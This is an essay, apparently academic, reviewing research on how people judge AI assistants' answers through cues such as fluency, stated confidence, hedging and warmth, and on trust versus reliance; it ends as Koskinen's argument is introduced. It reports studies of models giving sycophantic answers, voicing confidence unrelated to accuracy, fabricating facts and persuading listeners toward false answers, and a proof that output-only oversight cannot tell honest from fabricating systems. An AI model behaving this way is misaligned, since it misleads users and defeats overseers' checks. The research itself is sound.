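When a heart patient asks an AI assistant about his extra heartbeats, its track record, accountability and values give him little basis for judging the answer. He still has other cues, because the answer is polished, confident and friendly, responds to the details he gave, and arrives within seconds. If a cardiologist had written it, the patient could infer that she knew her subject and had considered his case carefully.

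Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls features such as fluency and helpfulness honest non-signals. They are honest because the system really has them, but they don't carry the information they would in a person, who usually needs knowledge to write fluently about a difficult subject. Maynard hypothesizes that AI systems may get past people's epistemic vigilance without deceiving anyone, because people check a message for reasons to doubt it and tend to accept it if they find none.

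| Cue | Usual source in a person | Source in a language model | What a listener may still infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Organised knowledge, or practice at speaking | Training to predict likely text | The model handles the language well |
| Stated confidence | Belief, held in check by the risk of being wrong | Patterns in its training text and the answers that raters preferred | Sometimes a good deal, if tests show that this model's confidence follows its accuracy |
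| Hedging | Doubt, or fear of blame | The same training, or a developer's rules about certain topics | Possible doubt, unless the same warning comes with every answer |
| Warmth | Goodwill, or a wish for something in return | Training and instructions about tone | What style the developer chose |
| Attentiveness | Time and interest spent on the listener | Processing of the user's message, at almost no extra cost | The answer may fit the details the user gave |
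| Apparent effort | Time spent on the problem | Settings and habits that make answers longer | There is more text to check |

### Why people may not discount these cues

People already ignore many signals that take no effort to produce. Any company can call its product the best, so shoppers give the claim little weight. Maynard argues that AI answers differ from such signals because readers can't see how little effort they took, and a page of clear technical prose looks as if it took expertise to write. Advertisers also have an obvious motive, whereas an assistant has no visible stake in being believed (though its developer may have one). And an assistant responds to each user's question, which would take effort from a person, while an advertisement is the same for everyone.

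Maynard describes four ways AI systems might weaken vigilance. The first is fluency, because people tend to find statements truer when they are easy to process, even when they know better or someone has warned them. The second is the combination of warmth and apparent competence, which in a person would suggest an expert who is willing to help. An AI system has nothing at risk, however, and may sound just as competent beyond the limits of its knowledge. Third, users may leave the evaluation to the system by asking it whether an argument is good or a source is trustworthy. Fourth, training that rewards answers people like can produce sycophancy without the signs of scheming that would expose a human flatterer.

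He expects these effects to be weaker when users have been warned about the system, know their decision is important, get clear feedback on errors, know the subject well, or compare the answer with other sources. The heart patient knows his decision is important and can ask a doctor, but he has no expertise and may never get feedback.

Maynard acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the hypothesis directly. He also thinks that even a perfectly accurate system could do harm, because users who lost the habit of evaluating its answers might not evaluate less reliable answers from elsewhere. That would be hard to test without following people for a long time.

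*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) makes a similar argument and reconciles it with Hugo Mercier's evidence that people are hard to fool. It argues that people are as vigilant as ever with AI, but the cues they rely on are no longer tied to a speaker's reputation and interests.

### Fluency and perceived truth

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports an experiment with 81 people that supports the idea that fluency can hide errors. Without added labels, participants gave fluent AI fabrications an average truth rating of 6.28 and accurate text 5.78. The difference could be due to chance, and a study of this size could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

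Readers can still doubt false claims that are written fluently. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write three conversations about exercise and mental health, matched in length and format. One was accurate, one was moderately pseudoscientific, and one was strongly pseudoscientific, claiming among other things that contracting muscles generate electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways. Each of 99 Polish students read one conversation. They rated the accurate one 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, the moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73, and the strongly pseudoscientific one 3.36.

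These readers were checking content against what they already knew, which works whoever wrote the text. Their checking was not very precise, because the difference between the two pseudoscientific versions could be due to chance. It would also help the heart patient less, since he knows almost no cardiology.

Rządeczka and colleagues also measured intellectual humility, the awareness that one's own views may be wrong. Humbler students found the two pseudoscientific conversations less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility was almost unrelated to ratings of the accurate one (−0.04). This suggests that humble readers are more discerning rather than more suspicious of everything. But only 33 students read each version, so the difference between these correlations could be due to chance.

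People who defend a false claim may give themselves away more than a language model does. In Jones and colleagues' experiment comparing human and AI advisers, some people had to argue against their original answer. In the final conversations, they persuaded 74% of listeners when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively. However, some of the human advisers may just have run out of arguments, and chance could explain the overall difference between humans and AI in how much the truth helped them persuade.

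### What models know and what users think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's information about its own reliability reaches users. They computed each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance the answer was right.

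The internal confidence of three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no information and 1 is perfect. Participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60, so the models' explanations conveyed little of the information in their internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

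In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. People seem to have treated length as a sign of effort or knowledge. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) suggests that length can also affect how well people catch errors. When the AI was wrong, participants answered only 25% to 54% of questions correctly, depending on the length of its output. Overall accuracy was highest with medium-length outputs, and long ones brought no comparable benefit.

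Participants responded strongly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues looked at the cases where an explanation happened to sound about as sure as the model's internal confidence warranted, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. This fits Li and Steyvers's point about novices who have nobody else to consult.

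### Whether stated confidence now follows accuracy

The models in that study are now old, and some later ones are good at stating how sure they are when someone asks. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers used the Brier score, for which lower is better:

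Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)².

The score is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. On questions with four options, a model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would average 0.1875.

| Who answered | Share right | Brier score |
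|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| One human tester, with internet access and a minute per question | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| Guessing at random and stating 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | not given here | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with honestly reported confidence. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test, so users could not assume that a recent model's confidence was informative.

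The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards both accuracy and good confidence, but comparing it with the score for a constant confidence helps to separate the two. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had stated 82.7% for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored about 0.143. Its actual score was 28% lower, so its confidence must have helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The human tester would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%, and actually scored 50% lower. This suggests that the human's confidence was more informative than the model's, although this is only one person. The unanswerable questions also made the task easier, since anyone who recognised them knew when to state a low number.

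Smaller models can be far more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports tests in which models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. One of them, Gemma-3-4B, was right only 15.7% of the time.

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends partly on how that confidence is expressed. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, then verbal hedges, and finally stated percentages. Calibration was better in English than in the other six languages.

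*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that models represent how likely they are to be right and how confident they will sound in nearly unrelated patterns of internal activity. The researchers adjusted that activity so that stated confidence matched the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, which made the stated confidence much better calibrated. A developer could therefore make a model's expressions of confidence more reliable without making its answers more accurate.

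Few users ask a model for a probability, so they rely on how sure the answer sounds. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier research in which models tended to give helpful, decisive answers and seldom hedged. In one 2023 study it covers, models stated an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

### How people read a hedge

The wording of an answer can largely determine whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people did so for different phrases:

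| How the answer began | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

People evidently notice hedges, but hedges convey probability imprecisely. "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" mean much the same, yet reliance differed by 16 points between them. Terranova and colleagues asked roughly ten native speakers of each of several languages what range of confidence various phrases implied. The ranges they gave averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide. Japanese speakers read confident phrases as less certain than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful phrases as more certain than most others did. A model whose hedges are tuned for English speakers could therefore mislead speakers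 of other languages.

A confident adviser can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know", gave wrong answers more often, and felt more confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants consulted the AI less, admitted ignorance somewhat more often, and got more answers right. This supports Maynard's expectation that people are more vigilant when an answer matters to them.

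### Warmth and human-like presentation

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a friendly tone makes people accept wrong answers. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right half the time, and they could also search the web. The friendly version of the chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but added emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!"

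Making the chatbot warmer roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer. It had no statistically reliable effect on agreement with right answers or on agreement overall, and it did not reliably make people less accurate. Participants rated the neutral version 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm version 5.66, so the experiment compared a friendly chatbot with a friendlier one and may have understated the effect of warmth.

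Checking depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they checked.

Warmth may be a sign of error in some systems. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the users sounded sad. Developers can make a model warm in other ways, so a warm answer is not always less reliable than a cold one, but these results give users no reason to treat warmth as evidence of accuracy.

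Some cues of competence have little effect. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant displayed either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check, and some versions also briefly explained their output. Participants noticed the extra functions, but neither the functions nor the explanation reliably made the assistant seem more intelligent or trustworthy. About a quarter of those shown an explanation did not report it afterwards, which suggests that they missed it.

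In a survey by Mao and colleagues, participants who found the assistant more intelligent also trusted it more, rating its ability, integrity and benevolence more highly. Among people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human-like rated its benevolence more highly, but not its ability or integrity. The survey measured all these impressions at once, so it cannot show which caused which. Participants rated the assistant only 2.61 out of 7 for human-likeness, so the results may not apply to chatbots with names, voices and personalities.

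### Whether sophisticated users are more vulnerable

Maynard also speculates that intelligent, well-educated users may be more vulnerable. They may use AI more, trust themselves to notice its errors, and make it part of their own thinking. A programmer might catch every faulty line of code without noticing that the AI had influenced which solutions she considered. Sophisticated people may also be better at finding reasons for beliefs they already hold, as Kahan and colleagues found in research on political disputes. Maynard stresses that nobody has tested this idea with AI, and that experience might instead make such users better at judging how much to trust it.

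The available evidence mostly suggests that people who think more carefully or know more are less easily swayed by AI. Across the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Those who rated themselves more expert in a subject were more accurate at the start, but no better at resisting the AI's arguments. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

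*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses "fluency" to mean a user's skill with AI, found that skilled users succeeded more often. The AI's failures were also more visible in their conversations, which gives them more chances to learn from its mistakes. But none of these studies measured gradual changes in how people think about a problem, so Maynard's programmer could still be at risk.

### What a learnable cue would have to be like

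People learn much of their vigilance. Maynard notes that they became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they might adjust to AI in the same way. But sceptical people mostly trust all advertisements less. Doing the same with AI could improve users' overall calibration without helping them tell which answers to doubt.

To learn when to trust an AI system's answers, users need an informative cue that they can notice without knowing the subject. They also need either enough feedback to learn what the cue means or someone else who has tested it. The cue has to stay informative when developers update the model or train it to give answers that people prefer.

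One cue from the experiments by Jones and colleagues shows how hard it is to meet all these conditions. The AI sometimes abandoned the answer it had to defend, in 8% of conversations when that answer was false but in only one of 1,467 when it was true. Backing down was therefore strong evidence that the answer was false, though it exposed only a small share of the false answers. But in the fourth experiment, which used a newer model, the AI never backed down in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the questions that most often made the AI back down, but this probably explains only part of the change.

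Pressing an ordinary assistant until it gives way would be a worse test, because a sycophantic assistant may abandon right answers too. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) gives a more general argument against relying on a model's text. It proves, under certain assumptions, that a supervisor who sees only the output and has limited means of checking it cannot tell an honest system from one that fabricates plausible answers. It recommends using signals that the model cannot independently control under standard training.

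Users can get a useful cue about whether an answer is right by asking the same question in several separate conversations. Suppose an assistant's first answer is right 90% of the time. Two further conversations both repeat that answer in 90% of the cases where it is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. If all three answers agree, the chance that the first is right rises to 95%. Otherwise, that chance falls to 60%, and the user knows to check the answer.

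The figures are invented, but the ranking by Terranova and colleagues suggests that agreement between repeated answers can be more informative than a model's stated confidence. People can notice whether answers agree without any expertise, although they would still need to know how informative agreement is for the model they are using. Checking for agreement also cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the assistant has learned a false claim about extra heartbeats, the heart patient could ask it ten times and get the same wrong answer.

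## How closely trust in AI follows its accuracy

A listener can trust an AI system too much, trust it too little, or trust it the right amount on average without knowing which answers to doubt. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 medical questions correctly, and four people state how confident they are in each answer.

| Listener | Average confidence in right answers | Average confidence in wrong answers | Overall average |
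|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Ben | 61% | 56% | 60% |
| Carla | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| David | 90% | 40% | 80% |

Anna trusts the assistant too much and Ben trusts it too little. Carla's average trust matches the assistant's accuracy exactly, but she can't tell which answers to check. Only David both trusts it the right amount overall and can tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

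If the argument from cues is right, few people will be like David, whether their average trust is too high or too low. Researchers can test the argument by changing the quality and the appearance of an AI system's answers one at a time. If trust followed accuracy closely, it would change mainly with quality.

Early research found that people can trust algorithms too little or too much. Qi and Wang recount that in 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people were especially reluctant to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster, a tendency that became known as algorithm aversion. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* suggests that people expect machines to be perfect, so they take any error as a sign of a basic fault, whereas they blame a person's error on circumstances. In 2019, Logg and colleagues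 described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, where people prefer an algorithm's advice to human judgement, particularly on subjects they know little about. According to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, later studies found that aversion depends on the task, on whether people have seen the algorithm fail, and on how much control they keep over the result.

### Identical advice under different labels

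In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same four exchanges, in which patients asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They told some readers that a doctor had written the replies, some that an AI chatbot had, and some that a doctor had worked with AI. ChatGPT had actually drafted all the replies, and a doctor had checked them.

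Readers rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought a doctor had written it without AI. In the second of two studies, they were also more willing to follow it. The effects were small. In the first study, a randomly chosen reader from the doctor group would rate the advice more reliable than one from the AI group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

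It can be sensible to discount advice because it came from an AI, and in 2024 many people had reason to think doctors more reliable than chatbots. But readers rated the doctor working with AI no more reliable than the AI alone, even though a doctor's check should catch some of the AI's mistakes.

People also have less trust in doctors who use AI for paperwork. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's trustworthiness. The average was 3.88 with no mention of AI, 3.66 if she used it for administration, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for treatment. Participants told that she used AI also rated her as less competent and were less willing to make an appointment. The differences between the three uses could be due to chance, so participants did not clearly distinguish uses that could affect their treatment from one that probably would not.

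The content of advice can affect trust more than its source. In the preregistered experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice from a licensed nurse somewhat more credible than advice from either of two AI sources. Whether the advice seemed intuitive made a bigger difference, especially when the risk was high. This is the kind of content checking that Sperber and colleagues describe. But good medical advice is sometimes counterintuitive, so patients who judge it by intuition may reject it whether it comes from a nurse or an AI.

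In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice and guessed whether an expert or AI had written it. Their guesses were about as accurate as chance, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. They may have favoured experts, or assumed that the advice they liked best came from one.

### What people say and what they do

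People who rate AI advice lower do not necessarily avoid it. At the end of their second study, Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. The share who saved it was 19.3% when the advice was attributed to a doctor, 18.5% for AI and 22.9% for a doctor working with AI, and the differences could be due to chance. The people who doubted the AI were still curious about it, though saving a link is far from following medical advice.

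*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews many mismatches between what people say about trusting AI and how they use it. It distinguishes between seeing a system as trustworthy, being willing to rely on it, and actually relying on it. In one study across several cultures, people said they trusted AI less than humans for moral advice, but both kinds of advice changed their judgements by similar amounts. Questionnaires can therefore understate how much people rely on AI. People can also say they trust a system but feel too anxious to use it.

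### When people accept wrong answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) compared doctors' answers with AI answers of high and low accuracy. Participants could not tell which were which. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' on most measures, and the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors' for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The more accurate AI answers scored best, so participants may have had some sense of quality, but not enough to rate a poor AI answer below a doctor's.

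Qi and Wang cite *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* as evidence that people overrate AI. The study's 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the AI would make something up. When participants had no money at stake, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, while those who could consult it got 9.2%. Some participants must therefore have given up answers they would have got right, as well as using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without stakes was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

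In a later experiment, the researchers paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer.

| | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 27% | 41% | 32% | Loss of 0.5 cents |
| With AI available | 16% | 8% | 76% | Loss of 6 cents |

Participants would have done better by declining every question. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. With no money at stake, participants declined to answer 1% of the time when the AI's answer appeared, compared with 35% when there was no AI.

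The researchers argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was almost always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to those models could reasonably expect a good answer. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people could not recognise a bad adviser from its answers, and weaker evidence that they trust AI too much in general. The experiments also had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people would also have followed a confident film buff.

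People can even overrate AI's help with work they know well. Qi and Wang describe a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools but still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then.

### When people reject right answers

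People can also be too wary of AI. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found in two experiments that people took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a human. A statistical model of their choices suggested they needed more evidence before deciding whether to agree with the AI. In one of the experiments, they also agreed with it less on difficult cases.

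This kind of caution is useful only if the advice is bad. Qi and Wang cite a 2023 study by Filiz and colleagues in which 70.8% of participants chose an algorithm's guidance for less serious decisions and 50.7% chose it for more serious ones. If the algorithm is better than the alternative, people who become more cautious as the stakes rise will reject it when it could help them most. In the film experiments, higher stakes also made people rely on AI less, which improved their accuracy because the advice was nearly always wrong. In both cases, people lowered their trust without knowing how good the advice was.

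A misleading cue can lead the same person both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when it expressed high confidence, even if they were wrong. When its confidence was low and poorly matched to its accuracy, people rejected advice that was right. A questionnaire that averaged their trust might not reveal either error, because the two could cancel out.

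An AI's confidence does not always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw an AI's verdicts on whether statements were truthful or deceptive. The AI was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others, and its confidence varied over five levels. People wrongly rejected confident verdicts that a statement was deceptive, which may be because they want more proof before they call someone a liar.

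The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in accuracy, in how confident they sounded, and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Advice improved people's performance, but less than it could have. Participants took too little account of the differences between advisers and gave too much weight to their own judgement. Yaniv's students also gave their own judgement too much weight when they saw one another's estimates, so some of the problem has little to do with AI.

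Too little trust may also be harder to correct than too much. In a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan that Qi and Wang discuss, people find out whether an AI was right only when they follow its recommendation. An employer who ignores an AI system's advice to hire someone never learns how that person would have done, so she can keep distrusting a good system indefinitely.

### What persuasion reveals about trust

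*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

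| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

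This is weaker evidence about trust in AI than it may seem. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI, so a general faith in AI cannot easily explain the AI's lead. People can also be persuaded by a good argument, whoever makes it. But policy arguments usually rest on facts, and few listeners could check 37 claims during a conversation, so they had to take most of them on trust.

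Listeners distinguished very little between accurate and inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners felt they had learned as much from them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7p. People were therefore willing to act on what the AI told them, although only £1 was at stake.

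Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants from the policy experiments again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance. All the persuaders were strangers to their listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI may not be more persuasive than people whom listeners already know and trust, such as a doctor who messages her patients.

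### Performance and morality

Everett and colleagues conclude that trust in AI depends both on whether a system works and on whether people think it is sincere and follows ethical principles, even if a machine has no real motives. Autonomous weapons might be more efficient than soldiers, for example, but people strongly distrust them, largely because the weapons seem less moral. In a study of 20 AI systems, perceived performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust in some, such as Google Maps, and perceived morality in others, such as killer drones.

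A gap between trust and accuracy is therefore not always a mistake. Suppose the heart patient avoids an accurate assistant because he thinks its maker will sell his medical data to an insurer. He could believe every answer it gives and still have a good reason not to use it. He would be mistaken only if he inferred from the company's conduct that the assistant was probably wrong about his heartbeat.

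Everett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, in which performance predicted trust in all five kinds of AI it covered. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the argument from cues, in which trust has nothing to do with quality. However, performance predicted trust less well for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. The argument from cues can explain this difference, because a passenger notices when a car brakes too late, while a chatbot's false answer may look just like a true one. Another possibility is that people judge chatbots partly as companions and so give less weight to accuracy.

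### Surveys and distrust of people

Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026) summarises findings by the Collective Intelligence Project, which held seven dialogues with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. AI chatbots ranked just below family doctors and research institutions for trust, and above elected officials, civil servants and faith leaders. While 55% of respondents trusted chatbots, only 34% trusted the companies behind them. Respondents often explained their trust by saying that a chatbot has no agenda, no ambition and no obvious reason to mislead them.

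The ranking does not show that people trust chatbots too much, because an opinion survey does not measure how accurate the chatbots' answers were. Trust in a politician also covers more than whether what she says is true. Voters want her to keep promises and not abuse her power, while a chatbot that only answers questions has fewer ways to disappoint them.

Survey answers also depend on the kind of AI in question. Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in human resources. People may also use AI often while giving it little autonomy. According to Project Liberty, three-quarters of respondents expected to use AI at work every week, but the share willing to let it act autonomously fell from about 30% to just over 22% in a year.

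Some people may turn to AI because they distrust other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this deferred trust. They asked 55 students at a Colombian university to choose between consulting an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on somebody. Students chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%, preferring AI for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Those who had reported less trust in peers, adults and priests were more likely to choose AI.

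That result does not show that distrust of people makes anyone trust AI more. The students had to choose one of five advisers, three of which were human. A student who distrusted all three had only the chatbot and the voice assistant left, so she would have chosen AI more often even if her opinion of it had not changed. The sample was also small, with 55 students, 45 of them women.

Other evidence, however, suggests that people who trust AI are not unusually suspicious of other people. Everett and colleagues report that people in England who generally trusted others more also tended to trust automation more, with a correlation of about 0.45. The link was weaker in Germany and Singapore. Distrust of a particular group, such as politicians, may still lead people to ask a chatbot about politics.

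### Comparing the explanations

AI has become more accurate, which probably explains much of people's average trust in it. Someone who has had many good answers from AI should expect the next one to be good, and this could explain much of the deference in the film experiments. However, people can't tell from a good overall record which particular answers to doubt.

Convenience helps explain why people use systems they rate poorly. An assistant replies in seconds, while a doctor's appointment may take weeks. The film experiments are partly consistent with this, since ten cents a question was enough to make people consult the AI less often. But if they had used it only because it was easy, their confidence in their answers should not have risen so much, so they seem to have believed what it told them.

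Low trust in institutions is consistent with respondents ranking chatbots above elected officials. It explains trust in chatbots' medical answers less well, because the same respondents ranked family doctors above chatbots. Low institutional trust may influence which adviser people choose, but it does not explain why they miss the adviser's mistakes.

Missing cues are the most direct explanation for that failure. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, models had information about which of their answers were likely to be right, but their text conveyed little of it to users. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people learned to prefer a better AI adviser only when they saw the correct answers. The low-accuracy medical answers and the invented film details fit the same pattern.

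These results do not show that the problem is peculiar to AI, because listeners also lack most of the usual cues, such as a licence, reputation or face, when they debate a person in an anonymous chat window. To separate the effects of AI from those of anonymity, researchers could give some patients advice from a named cardiologist with a licence and a known record, and others advice from an AI system, with the same errors planted in both. If the argument from cues is right, the difference in patients' trust between right and wrong answers should be larger for the cardiologist than for the AI. None of these experiments made that comparison. Because people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, the cardiologist's advantage might be small unless her patients could also see her record or hear her admit when she was unsure.

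## Whether reliability is enough without trust

Someone with a fever acts on a thermometer's reading once he knows the thermometer is accurate, even though it has no concern for him. If people should treat AI systems in the same way, it does not matter that an assistant has no licence to lose and no concern for the heart patient. The patient would need evidence that the assistant is accurate, and missing trust cues would be a problem only because they make that evidence harder to get.

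Many scientists already seem to treat reliability as enough without trust. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, although nobody can fully follow how it reaches a prediction. *Scientific slop* notes that researchers worldwide adopted it and have cited it nearly 50,000 times, and concludes that they valued the result rather than the process.

A thermometer is an easy case, however, because its owner can compare it with a second one. If it is right at 37 and 39 degrees, it is almost certainly right at 38, whereas an AI system's abilities are too uneven for a few correct answers to be much evidence that its other answers are right. A thermometer also reports only temperature, so it can't steer its owner towards a particular treatment. Even so, most owners never test their thermometers and instead trust a manufacturer and a standards body to have done it.

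### What trust adds to reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986 by arguing that people who trust can be betrayed, whereas people who merely rely on something can be disappointed. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (Nguyen, 2022) illustrates the difference with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past his door at five to twelve every day and starts using this as his signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't pass one day, the lecturer may be late, but he has no grounds for complaint, as he would if the colleague had promised to knock.

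Baier thought that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that patients can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill from her. Most later accounts have dropped goodwill and instead require that the trusted person has made a commitment, or treats other people's dependence on her as a reason to act. Trust in a doctor may therefore not require goodwill, but on these accounts it still differs from reliance on a thermometer, which cannot make commitments.

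In a 1991 paper, Hardwig argued that science needs trust of this moral kind. No member of a large research team can recheck everything the others did, so what each member knows depends partly on the others' character. He called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". A good record is not enough, because a colleague who has always been accurate could still invent data when nobody is checking.

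Machines aren't necessarily safer to rely on than people, because people decide how machines work. A thermometer can't decide to deceive anyone, but a dishonest maker can design a machine to give misleading results. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test was running, and the company admitted it.

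### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sets out a detailed argument that reliability is not enough. Social epistemology is the study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another. Her argument concerns scientists, but a layperson who asks an AI system about medicine depends on it at least as heavily. It has four premises:

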